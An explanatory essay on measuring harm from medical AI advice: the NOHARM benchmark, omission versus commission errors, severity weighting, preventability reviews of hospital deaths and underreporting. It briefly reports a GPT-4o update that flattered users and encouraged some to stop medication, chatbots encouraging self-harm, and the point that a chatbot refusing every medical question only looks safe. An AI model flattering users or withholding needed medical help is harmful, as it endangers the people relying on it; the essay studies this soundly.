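Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a benchmark based on potential severity in *First, do NOHARM* (2025). The figures here come from the much larger version they published in July 2026.

The cases come from Stanford Health Care, where primary care physicians send written questions about their patients to specialists. The researchers chose 100 such consultations, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then picked ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. With these variants, the benchmark has 1,100 tasks.

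Wu and colleagues asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations in each case, to find out what a physician might do. The models proposed 17,278 recommendations, and merging duplicates left 4,249. For a simple urinary infection, good recommendations would include a urine test and a standard antibiotic, and bad ones would include opioids for the pain.

Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9, which produced 12,747 ratings. The scale combines an established method for judging whether a treatment is appropriate with the WHO grades of harm.

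| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error | Severity of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The physician should do this | Leaving it out | Severe, moderate or mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Nothing | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The physician should not do this | Recommending it | Mild, moderate or severe |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it dropped one grade. An LLM judge then compared each model's written advice with the list of actions for that case. The judge agreed with physicians on which actions the advice contained (kappa = 0.80) about as closely as physicians agreed with one another (0.78).

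In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. Her physician asked whether she could continue the drug. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

### Severe errors in 3 to 25 percent of cases

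Wu and colleagues focused on 20 general models and four tools built for doctors, which look up medical sources before they answer. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that following the systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 5.4 percent of cases for the doctors' tools and 8.9 to 24.6 percent for the general models, depending on the system. The differences among the four tools were not statistically significant. The researchers tested the systems in the spring of 2026, so newer models may do better.

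Palmer also describes a New York University study, published a month earlier, that reached the opposite conclusion. In it, general models beat two tools made for doctors on medical knowledge questions and on real questions from physicians. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they differ in many ways, including their questions and scoring methods. A system can also answer more questions well and still omit a vital step more often.

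The benchmark also includes a "Do Nothing" baseline, an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. It carried potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than any model. In the other 63 percent, no omission carried that potential, so a model could make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous.

More than 80 percent of all severe errors were omissions. If that share holds for the worst model, which made severe errors in 24.6 percent of cases, it left out a critical action in about 20 of every 100 cases. Only 37 of every 100 cases required a critical action, so the model failed in more than half of those. The 24.6 percent figure therefore understates how often the model failed when a critical action was needed.

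Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized trial with 101 American physicians, each of whom wrote plans for six of the cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher with AI available, but still lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model's advice.

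### How far to trust the severity grades

Wu and colleagues report that their physicians' ratings were 95.5 percent concordant on appropriate and inappropriate actions. This figure isn't corrected for chance.

A bigger problem is that the three ratings counted as "concordant" if they fell within a three-point range. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 qualify, although they stand for a mild, a moderate and a severe error. The 95.5 percent is good evidence that the physicians agreed about what a doctor should do, but it isn't evidence that they agreed about how much harm an error would cause.

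The requirement for three matching ratings protects the severe grade from one alarmed physician but, like any unanimity rule, it also lowers the count.

Other features of the benchmark raise the count. The LLM judge was strict and often recorded an omission when a model had implied an action without stating it. Many omissions involved counseling and follow-up, such as telling the patient when to come back, and a physician might do these things without being told. The rates also apply only if the physician follows the advice exactly and adds nothing. Wu and colleagues warn that the rates are not estimates of how often patients are harmed.

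### Harms of omission

At least four-fifths of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, which a reviewer who looked only for dangerous statements would miss. The Global Trigger Tool would be a poor model for reviewing medical advice from AI because it leaves out harms of omission as far as possible. But reviewers agree least about omissions, as the New York hospital reviews and the Hausa study both found.

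NOHARM makes omissions easier to judge by using a list, written in advance, of what a good answer should contain. The judge only has to check whether each item is there, rather than imagine what the user needed. Physicians have to write and rate a list for every case, which nobody can do for millions of ordinary conversations. But a developer could do it for a small set of important situations, such as chest pain, an overdose or a threat of suicide.

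If a grading scheme doesn't penalize omissions, a chatbot that refuses every medical question would look perfectly safe, because it would never recommend a dangerous drug. NOHARM does penalize omissions, so this chatbot would score as badly as the adviser who recommends nothing.

*IatroBench* (2026) scores omission harm and commission harm separately for six models, with higher scores for worse harm. All six models had higher average scores for omission harm (0.79 to 2.28) than for commission harm (at most 0.61).

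| Model | Omission harm | Commission harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

A Claude Opus model also did the scoring, so another judge needs to confirm that model's own low score for omissions. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large doesn't have that problem. GPT-5.2 seldom gave harmful advice but left out more than Mistral Large did. If both kinds of harm count equally, GPT-5.2 looks safer, with a total of 1.22 against 1.47. If omissions count three times as much, Mistral Large looks safer, with a total of 3.19 against 3.48.

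### When the weights decide the ranking

Severity weights raise the same difficulty. To combine grades into one score, researchers have to decide how many mild harms are as bad as a severe one. NOHARM's main score gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. (The percentages of cases with severe harm don't depend on these weights.)

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. Model A makes 40 mild errors, 5 moderate and 5 severe. Model B makes 100 mild errors, 8 moderate and 1 severe.

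| Weights (mild : moderate : severe) | Model A | Model B | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 50 | 109 | A |
| 1 : 2 : 3 | 65 | 119 | A |
| 1 : 8 : 24 | 200 | 188 | B |
| 1 : 10 : 100 | 590 | 280 | B |

If a moderate error has a weight of 8, the models' ranking reverses when the weight of a severe error reaches 21. At NOHARM's weights, regrading just one of model A's severe errors as moderate would lower its total from 200 to 184 and put it ahead. Weighting severe harm heavily makes sense morally, but it means that a few disputed grades can decide the ranking.

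### Who should set the weights?

Wu and colleagues tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest ones at which small changes to the weights hardly affected the ranking of the models. This guards against ranking reversals like the one in the table, at least for the models they tested. But this method can't show that one severe error is as bad as three moderate ones, as the weights imply, because that is a judgment about what matters to patients.

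Developers are badly placed to choose the weights alone, because they can see which weights favor their own product and have an incentive to choose those. Palmer reports that Doximity, which makes one of the four tools for doctors, boasted of outranking its rival OpenEvidence on NOHARM, although the differences were too small to be significant.

Clinicians can judge how disabling an injury is, but they have no special authority on how much disability a person should accept to avoid a small risk of death. Patients and users are better placed to decide that, though they won't all agree. A regulator could survey them and fix a set of severity weights before anyone runs the test.

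Leaving out a type of harm gives it a weight of zero. Wu and colleagues told their physicians to ignore financial harm, so advice that led a patient to waste their savings on a harmless test would not count as harmful. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) includes economic harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy among its seven dimensions, so someone has to decide how severe a financial loss is compared with an injury.

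Researchers can avoid imposing their own answer by publishing the number of harms at each grade. Sometimes readers will then find that the weights don't matter. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights for mild, moderate and severe harm, then

weighted total = w₁ × (all harms) + (w₂ − w₁) × (moderate or severe harms) + (w₃ − w₂) × (severe harms)

Every multiplier is positive as long as worse harms have higher weights, so a model with fewer harms on all three counts will have the lower total whatever the weights. Model A has 50 harms in all, 10 that are moderate or severe, and 5 that are severe. Model B has 109, 9 and 1. Model A has fewer harms on the first count and Model B has fewer on the other two, so nobody can rank them without deciding how much worse a severe harm is than a mild one.

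## Can reviewers tell whether a harm could have been prevented?

A severity grade shows how bad a harm was, but not whether anyone could have avoided it. Reviewers therefore also judge preventability, meaning whether proper care would have prevented the harm.

The best-known figure in patient safety depends on this judgment. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans in hospital each year. It collected no new data. It took rates from the Harvard study and from the original Utah and Colorado study, and applied them to the 33.6 million admissions to US hospitals in 1997. The Harvard rates reproduce the upper figure:

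33.6 million admissions × 3.7% with an adverse event × 13.6% of those fatal × 58% involving an error ≈ 98,000 deaths

In Utah and Colorado, adverse events were rarer (2.9 percent of admissions) and less often fatal (6.6 percent), which gives about 64,000 deaths, including those that could not have been prevented.

The 58 percent is the share of all adverse events in which the Harvard reviewers found an error, so this calculation assumes the same share for fatal ones. *How many deaths are due to medical error* found that the original studies had not defined a preventable adverse event or formally tested whether reviewers could reliably judge which events were preventable.

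Clement McDonald and colleagues at Indiana University also argued that the Institute had wrongly treated patients' adverse events as the cause of their deaths, according to California Healthline's *Indiana Scientists Question IOM Report*. *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2016) gives an example. A man whose organs are failing from sepsis gets an antibiotic to which he is allergic and develops a rash. Doctors change the drug, and a week later he dies of organ failure. The adverse event was preventable, but the error probably didn't cause his death.

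The Harvard researchers disagreed about the estimate. Brennan saw no evidence that reviewers could reliably judge whether errors had caused injuries. Leape, in *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated* (2000), conceded that hindsight may have inflated the number of deaths, but argued that medical records leave out many errors. Leape also reexamined the deaths that the study had attributed to negligence. In 14 percent of them, the patient was severely ill and the added injury was enough to cause death. In the other 86 percent, Leape considered the error a major factor, as when a patient with an abnormal heart rhythm had a stroke after doctors failed to prescribe a blood thinner. This suggests that few of the deaths merely coincided with an error, but Leape had helped to run the study and knew how every case ended.

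### The same deaths, read again

Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested reviewers' judgments of preventability in 2001. They had physicians review 111 deaths at seven hospitals for US military veterans, excluding patients admitted only for comfort care. The physicians completed 383 reviews, including a dozen or more for some deaths.

KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that the physicians rated 22.7 percent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with optimal care, and 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable. But in almost every case where one physician blamed an error for the death, most of the others who read the record disagreed. Hayward and Hofer estimated that with optimal care, only 0.5 percent of the patients would have lived for another three months in good health. Newspapers converted this figure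 into 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year.

In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, Leape (2001) replied that 6 percent was remarkably close to the 8 percent in the Harvard study, so the headline should have been that the new study confirmed the old one. Leape also pointed out that 6 percent of 111 deaths is only seven patients, and that elderly veterans can't represent the whole country.

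The similarity between 6 and 8 percent is weaker support than it looks, because hindsight could have inflated both figures.

Leape also suspected that Hayward and Hofer's reviewers wanted to show that the problem was smaller than people said. They may have, but they did their reviews in the late 1990s, probably before the Institute's report made the figures famous.

The drop from 6 percent to 0.5 percent comes from a statistical correction for disagreement between the reviewers and from the decision to count only patients who would have lived for three more months. Leape called that decision "ethically indefensible" because a dying patient is also entitled to good care. Better measurement can't settle which deaths matter, but researchers can at least publish the figure with and without the three-month rule.

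### Where the disagreement comes from

Hofer later joined a British team that examined why reviewers disagree. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) combined the 111 American deaths with 191 deaths of older patients in England and Wales who had been admitted with breathing problems. Each reviewer judged preventability twice, once on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not" and once on a scale from 0 to 100.

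The finer scale didn't make reviews more reliable. The reliability of a single review was 0.27 on both scales in the UK, and 0.23 and 0.22 in the US. About three-quarters of the variation in ratings therefore came from something other than differences between the deaths. The table shows the sources of variation on the five-point scale.

| Source of variation | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between deaths | 27% | 23% |
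| Some reviewers being stricter than others overall | 14% | 17% |
| Everything else | 58% | 60% |

Suppose Dr. Shah rates nearly every death as more preventable than her colleagues do. Her strictness belongs in the second row. She might also be unusually harsh about one death from a missed infection because she once missed one herself, or she might have rated the same record differently on another day. The last row combines these two effects, which the researchers couldn't separate because no reviewer rated the same record twice.

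Making all reviewers equally strict would improve reliability only slightly, because the last row is the largest. In the UK study, reducing the second row to zero would raise reliability from 0.27 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.58), or about 0.32.

Averaging several independent reviews of the same death helps more. If one review has reliability r, the average of n reviews has

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

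If a single review has a reliability of r = 0.25, averaging two reviews raises it to 0.40 and averaging four raises it to 0.57. It takes twelve to reach 0.80, the standard Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for deciding whether a particular death was preventable. Few hospitals would have the resources to review each death twelve times. A hospital that only wants its overall rate of preventable deaths needs fewer reviews per death, because it also averages over many deaths.

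These low figures are typical. In a later review of 23 studies, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) found that kappa for the preventability of deaths ranged from 0.10 to 0.50.

### Under 1 percent

In each country, reviewers rated the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9 percent of individual reviews. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues statistically removed random error and differences between reviewers, less than 1 percent of deaths remained in those categories. When preventable deaths are rare, random rating errors add more deaths to the preventable count than they remove.

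The study's figure of fewer than 1 patient in 100 may understate how many patients better care would have saved, because it counts only deaths that were more likely than not to be preventable. Suppose 100 patients die, and each would have had a 15 percent chance of surviving with better care. The study's method would count none of these deaths as preventable, because each patient's chance was below 50 percent, even though better care would have saved about 15 people.

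The reviewers' average rating in the UK was 17.5 out of 100, but this doesn't mean that 17.5 percent of the patients could have lived. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn that physicians are poor at estimating absolute probabilities. They think reviewers can roughly rank deaths by how preventable they were, but can't produce a "casualty count."

### 251,454 deaths or 25,000?

Researchers have still tried to count deaths from medical error. Makary and Daniel (2016) put the US total at 251,454 a year, which would make medical error the country's third leading cause of death. Shojania and Dixon-Woods point out that this figure is the average of four earlier estimates, three of which came from studies with no stated method for judging whether an adverse event had caused a death. One of the three, by Classen and colleagues, found nine such deaths in 795 admissions. Makary and Daniel multiplied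 that rate by all US admissions and got more than 400,000 deaths.

Shojania and Dixon-Woods prefer studies that set out to judge whether deaths were preventable. The largest they cite is *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015). Its reviewers examined 3,400 deaths in England and judged that 3.6 percent had at least an even chance of being avoidable. Applying that rate to the about 700,000 hospital deaths in the US each year gives roughly 25,000 such deaths.

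That figure is more believable, but it also depends on who reviews the deaths and what they are asked. Reviewers in the English study agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.45), and the share of deaths they judged preventable fell from 5.2 percent in 2009 to 3.0 percent in 2012 and 2013. Care may have improved, but the later patients also seemed sicker, and Hogan and colleagues suspect that reviewers had become more reluctant to criticize other clinicians. The researchers also asked reviewers a different question. In 2009 they asked whether problems in care had contributed to the death, and later they asked whether the death could have been avoided without those problems. A problem can contribute to a death that would have happened anyway, so the new wording may have led reviewers to count fewer deaths.

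In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), four physicians rated how preventable each of 480 deaths at a Canadian hospital was. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.14. Using a latent class model, as Forster and colleagues did for adverse events, the researchers put 8.4 percent of the deaths in a group they labeled "possibly preventable." They included "possibly" because a physician who rated a death from this group still had a 50 percent chance of giving it 25 or less out of 100.

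### Knowing how the story ended

Reviewers of hospital deaths know that the patient died, which makes the care look worse. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) asked 191 Dutch physicians to judge the care in written cases. They told each physician, at random, that the patient had done well or badly, or told them nothing about the outcome.

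Physicians read about the same care for a patient with abdominal pain, but not all of them were told the same outcome. Among those told that the outcome was good, 88 percent rated the care as adequate, compared with 84 percent of those not told the outcome and 44 percent of those told that it was bad. Physicians who were told of a bad outcome also estimated that its chance had been 32 percent, compared with 15 percent among those not told the outcome.

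The outcome made no difference in a case where the care was excellent, but it did in the three cases where the care was more open to criticism, which are the kind preventability reviewers have to decide. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* found a similar effect among 62 supervisors of trainee doctors, who rated the same decisions 6.26 out of 10 on average after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

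Raters of AI outputs seldom know the outcome, which is an advantage when they judge an output's quality. They lose this advantage when a case comes from a lawsuit or a news story, because the outcome is already known. A developer investigating such a case could mix the transcript with similar ones and have raters judge them all before they learn which user was harmed.

### Seven definitions

Reviewers also lack an agreed definition of preventability. *What is preventable harm in healthcare?* (Nabhan, Elraiyah and colleagues, 2012) found seven kinds of definition in 127 publications. Under the most common kind, with 44 percent of the definitions, harm was preventable if it had an identifiable cause that someone could have changed. Under others, it was preventable if a reasonable change in procedure would stop it from happening again (23 percent), or if staff had departed from a guideline (16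 percent). A few definitions treated all harm as preventable.

Suppose a man gets a bloodstream infection from a tube in his vein, although the nurses followed every step of the guideline. The infection was not preventable by the guideline definition. But if the hospital could switch to a tube that resists bacteria, it was preventable by the definition based on future procedures. Nabhan and colleagues also note that the most common definition is partly circular, because it comes close to defining a preventable harm as one with a preventable cause.

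The Maastricht committee's two rounds of review show how unstable the judgment can be. Of the adverse events it assessed in both rounds, it considered 17 potentially preventable the first time and 11 the second, but only 10 both times (kappa = 0.32). When a different doctor presented the case in the second round, kappa was 0.03, almost exactly what chance would produce, though with so few cases the true value could be as high as 0.55. Klein and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition. Under their own definition, a harm was preventable if, in retrospect, certain measures could have prevented it, which encourages reviewers to rely on hindsight.

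A better definition would probably help, but the main difficulty would remain. Reviewers have to judge whether better care would have saved the patient, and they can't find the answer in the record, however carefully they read, because it describes only what happened.

### Did the output cause the harm?

Reviewers of AI harm have to decide both whether the output caused the harm and whether a reasonable model would have avoided it. The answers can differ. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a cough medicine but the user follows the label on the bottle, the output caused no injury, even though a reasonable model would have given the right dose. If a chatbot properly suggests a common allergy pill and the user has a rare reaction, the output helped cause an injury, but a reasonable model would have given the same advice.

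Courts often use a "but-for" test of causation, which asks whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's action. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that this is hard to prove for AI, and finds that people assigned more causality and blame to a human than to an AI, even when both had made the same decision. Raters who share this tendency may attribute too little of an injury to a chatbot when the user chose to follow its advice.

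Breaking the judgment into parts may help. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, distinguishes four questions: whether someone contributed to a harm, intended it, had a duty to prevent it, and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. A rater could answer each one separately instead of giving a single preventability score.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) expresses the causal comparison as a formula. In simplified form,

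harm of output d₁ compared with baseline d₀ = average of max(0, Y₀ − Y₁)

Y₁ is 1 if the user is well after the output and 0 if not, and Y₀ is defined the same way for the baseline. The difference counts only when the user would have been well with the baseline but isn't well with the output. The "max" keeps a user the chatbot helped from canceling out one it injured.

Even a perfect experiment can't measure this exactly, because nobody sees both Y₀ and Y₁ for the same person. Suppose researchers randomly assign thousands of people to use a chatbot or not, and 12 percent of the users are harmed, compared with 10 percent of the others. The chatbot may have harmed 2 percent of its users and protected nobody. Or it may have harmed all 12 percent, while protecting a different 10 percent who would have been harmed without it. The experiment shows that the chatbot caused more harm than it prevented,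 but not how many people it harmed.

Unlike hospitals, AI developers can rerun part of an event. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reran conversations from points where a chatbot had responded in a worrying way. When the researchers replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one, the chatbot's new response was less worrying. When they replaced the chatbot's worrying response with a safer one, its next response improved too. These results are good evidence about what drives the chatbot's behavior, but they can't show what a real user would have done after reading the safer response.

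### Avoidable compared with what?

Both the formula and any claim that a reasonable model would have avoided a harm need a baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate as the share of people harmed by one action relative to a named alternative, so the rate can change if the alternative does.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her calf is swollen and painful after a long flight. It replies that she has probably pulled a muscle and should stretch. She actually has a blood clot, which reaches her lungs the next day. A reviewer could compare the chatbot's answer with at least four things.

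| Standard | How to apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Send her message to several current models | They may all make the same mistake |
| A professional | Ask physicians how they would reply to her message | She may not have had a physician to ask |
| A web search | Search for her symptoms | Nobody knows which result she would have believed |
| No answer at all | Ask what she would have done without advice | She might have gone to a clinic or to bed |

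The web search and the missing answer are most useful for judging causation, because either might really have happened instead. If she would have gone to bed anyway, the chatbot's answer made no difference to the clot.

No answer and a web search are both poor standards for judging the model. If the comparison is with no answer, a chatbot's failure to mention the clot counts as a fault only if it talked her out of seeking help, so most harms of omission are missed. NOHARM includes an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, which shows how much harm can come from giving no advice. Comparison with a web search is also too lenient, because dangerous advice doesn't count against the model if it is already online.

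*Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, in which free availability is one of several considerations, along with how directly Claude caused the harm. Under the same guidance, Claude should never regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

Other models and professionals are better standards for judging whether the harm was avoidable. If four out of five current models produce advice that the woman should have her leg checked that day, it is hard to argue that a reasonable model would have left it out. The comparison takes little effort, and any outsider can repeat it. But the standard is low when all the models share a weakness, and it changes with every new release, so an answer that was acceptable in January may count as a failure in December.

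Judgments are more consistent when reviewers use a professional standard. *Epidemiology of Patient Harms in New Zealand*, a plan for reviewing family doctors' records, bases preventability on what a "reasonable" doctor would have done. To apply this standard to a chatbot, reviewers would have to specify that this hypothetical doctor sees only the user's message. Otherwise they would blame the chatbot for not feeling the woman's leg, when they could fairly blame it only for not asking about other symptoms or sending her to someone who could examine her.

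A sensible procedure would be to have professionals write down the minimum safe answer before they learn what happened, and then check how many current models provide it. The reviewer should also send the message to the original model many times. If that model recommends a check in 95 of 100 attempts, it is unreliable and may need a different remedy from a model that always misses the clot.

### Reviewing cases without counting them

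Hospitals can learn from a harm without deciding exactly how preventable it was. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review cases that ended badly to find out what to change. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose similar reviews for AI tools that clinicians use, covering injuries and near misses.

When someone reports a problem, staff save the prompt, the output, the model version and any logs. They also record what a safe output would have been, as an explicit standard for comparison. A panel then identifies what exposed the weakness, how the AI or the way people used it created the risk, how this affected care, and what the hospital should change. Each change has a deadline and one person responsible for it.

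In one example, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new doctor to refill her methotrexate, and her pill bottle is labeled for daily use. Patients normally take this drug once a week for arthritis, and taking it daily can be fatal. Her old records don't show how often she should take it. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the daily refill. The proposed remedies include an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug, a warning when outside records are incomplete, and a pharmacist's review. The panel can recommend all of these without deciding how much the label, the records, the model and the doctor each contributed to the error.

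Two clinicians classified five such examples in four ways each and agreed on all 20 classifications. This demonstrates the method but doesn't test its reliability, because there were only five cases, all invented, and the two raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that other reviewers and hospitals still need to try the method. The method also doesn't cover people who use consumer chatbots on their own, because they have no hospital to hold a review.

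The number of cases that reach such a panel doesn't measure the rate of harm. Staff can report a case only if they notice that something went wrong and realize that an AI tool was involved, so a hospital with more reports may just have more observant staff.

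## How much harm goes uncounted?

Researchers can find out how much harm goes unreported by reviewing patients' records and checking which of the injuries anyone had reported. Classen and colleagues compared ways of detecting harm at three US hospitals with well-established safety programs. Using the Global Trigger Tool, their reviewers found 354 adverse events in 795 records. An automated search of discharge codes, which hospitals also use to track safety, found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained 4.

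*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar comparison at 14 Dutch hospitals. Physicians using the Harvard method had found 498 adverse events in 5,375 records from 2004. The researchers looked for these events in staff incident reports, informal and formal complaints, and legal claims. Only 18, or 3.6 percent, appeared in any of them.

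Staff and patients at these hospitals filed 9,432 usable reports that year, 422 of them about patients in the sample. But only 23 of the 422 described an adverse event that the reviewers had found. A family might complain about how the doctors spoke to them, for instance, without mentioning a wrong dose they didn't know about.

Other comparisons give similar figures. Wald and Shojania, in *Incident Reporting*, cite research suggesting that 1.5 percent of adverse events lead to an incident report. They write that the same research found that one teaching hospital's risk management system detected 4 of 174 events (2.3 percent). The 174 seems to count some events twice, and without the duplicates the share is about 3 percent. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review that put the share at about 4 percent of the events that trigger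 tools find.

Hospitals did much better in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), which followed up on the injuries found in the office's study of Medicare patients in October 2018. The hospitals had captured about half of them. But the Inspector General counted an injury as captured if any of a hospital's surveillance systems had picked it up. These hospitals found more harm largely because they actively looked for it. Record reviews and live patient monitoring flagged most of the captured injuries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

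The Inspector General found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe injuries than temporary ones, so the missing reports are not limited to trivial injuries. In the Dutch study, the reported events were somewhat more severe on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 18 reported events, the study had about one chance in three of detecting a difference of that size.

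### Two methods, different injuries

Record review misses injuries too. The study behind the 1.5 percent figure, *Physician reporting compared with medical-record review to identify adverse medical events* (1993), used two methods on the same 3,146 admissions. Junior doctors who were asked to report adverse events by email reported 89, and a separate record review found 85, but only 41 patients appeared on both lists.

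The overlap between two lists can be used to estimate how much both of them missed, a technique that epidemiologists call capture-recapture. The doctors reported 41 of the 85 cases that the record review found, or 48 percent. If they were just as likely to report the cases that the record review missed, then their 89 reports are also 48 percent of the true total:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (89 × 85) / 41 ≈ 185

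Record review alone gives a rate of 2.7 percent of admissions. Combining the two lists raises the rate to 4.2 percent, and adding an estimate of the cases missed by both raises it to 5.9 percent.

This estimate depends on the two methods missing cases independently. If both find dramatic injuries more easily than subtle ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will be too high if some of the cases on only one list were not adverse events.

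Researchers in southwestern France compared three methods of detecting adverse events on the same 778 patients in seven hospitals. One team collected data on a single day, another followed patients throughout their stay, and a third reviewed their records afterward. Ward staff confirmed which patients had had an adverse event. Among medical and surgical patients, following them throughout their stay identified 70 percent of the confirmed cases and record review identified 66 percent. The one-day survey raised many false alarms and found none of the most serious events.

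Following patients also identified 64 percent of the preventable cases, compared with 40 percent for record review. The junior doctors' emails showed the same pattern, with 62.5 percent of the events they reported being preventable, compared with 32 percent of those in the record review. People on the ward can probably explain what should have happened, while a record seldom contains an admission of a mistake.

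The results also differ between two kinds of record review. Unbeck and colleagues tested the Harvard method and the Global Trigger Tool on the same 350 Swedish admissions. The shares of patients harmed were fairly close, but the Harvard team found 151 adverse events and the trigger team found 99. Each team then reviewed the events that only the other had found, which raised the totals to 155 and 137. Most of the original gap therefore came from injuries that the trigger team had overlooked rather than from disagreement about what counts as harm.

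The teams also differed in experience. The Harvard team's nurse and one of its physicians knew orthopedics, while the trigger team came from other specialties. That may be why the trigger team missed some nerve injuries and a badly treated fracture. The gap might have been smaller with a different pair of teams. Across 48 studies in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, the share of admissions with an adverse event ranged from 7 to 69 percent.

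### Why injuries go uncounted

Some injuries go uncounted because hospital staff don't think of them as harm. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, and explained them as known complications or side effects. But a known side effect, such as bleeding caused by a blood thinner, is still an injury caused by care.

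Staff may also recognize an injury but not report it. Wald and Shojania describe a hospital where researchers prompted junior doctors every morning to report adverse events. The number of reports rose, then quickly fell when the prompting stopped.

Some injuries are never written down in the patient's record. Classen and colleagues describe their count as probably a minimum because nobody watched the patients' care as it happened.

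Finally, reviewers may miss an injury that the record mentions because no trigger leads them to it. Unbeck's trigger team missed many cases of urinary retention, which were covered only by the tool's catch-all triggers for "other" problems. The team also missed a refracture, partly because of the 20-minute limit.

Harm from AI can go uncounted for the same reasons:

| Reason | In a hospital | With a chatbot |
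|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognizes the harm | Staff call a bleed a side effect | A user never learns that the advice was wrong |
| Nobody reports it | A busy doctor skips the form | A user is embarrassed, or doesn't know whom to tell |
| The record is silent | Nobody writes down a fall | The user is injured after the chat ends |
| No trigger leads to it | The tool has no specific trigger for the injury | A detector built to find threats passes polite bad advice |

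### What reaches an incident database

The best-known public records of harm from AI are incident databases, which mostly collect news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents in 2026, mostly from articles that volunteers had submitted and editors had checked. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories, had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

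A harm has to pass through six stages to enter such a database. Someone has to be able to detect it, recognize that an AI system was involved, keep a record and tell somebody who will publicize it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. Even if half of the harms that reached each stage passed it, fewer than 2 percent would enter the database.

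Some harms are much more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral on social media, after which the company issues a public statement. The other extreme is a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system. Private, slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot are also unlikely to make the news.

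*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about complaints on social media. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and encourage some of them to stop taking their medication. Users posted so many examples that the company withdrew the update about a week later. The problem affected all kinds of users and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Complaints about a fault that gave bad advice to a few hundred people with a rare disease would be much less likely to spread.

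Dai and colleagues propose letting anyone who uses an AI system report a bad experience with it, and then looking for patterns in the reports. They knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. It could reveal unexpected problems, but hospital experience suggests it would not show how often harm occurs. Wald and Shojania explain that incident reports probably miss many events, and that nobody knows how many opportunities for an incident there were.

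Databases can also overcount. The OECD monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so it may count a follow-up story a month later as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in which US chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three incidents remained, in which four people were harmed.

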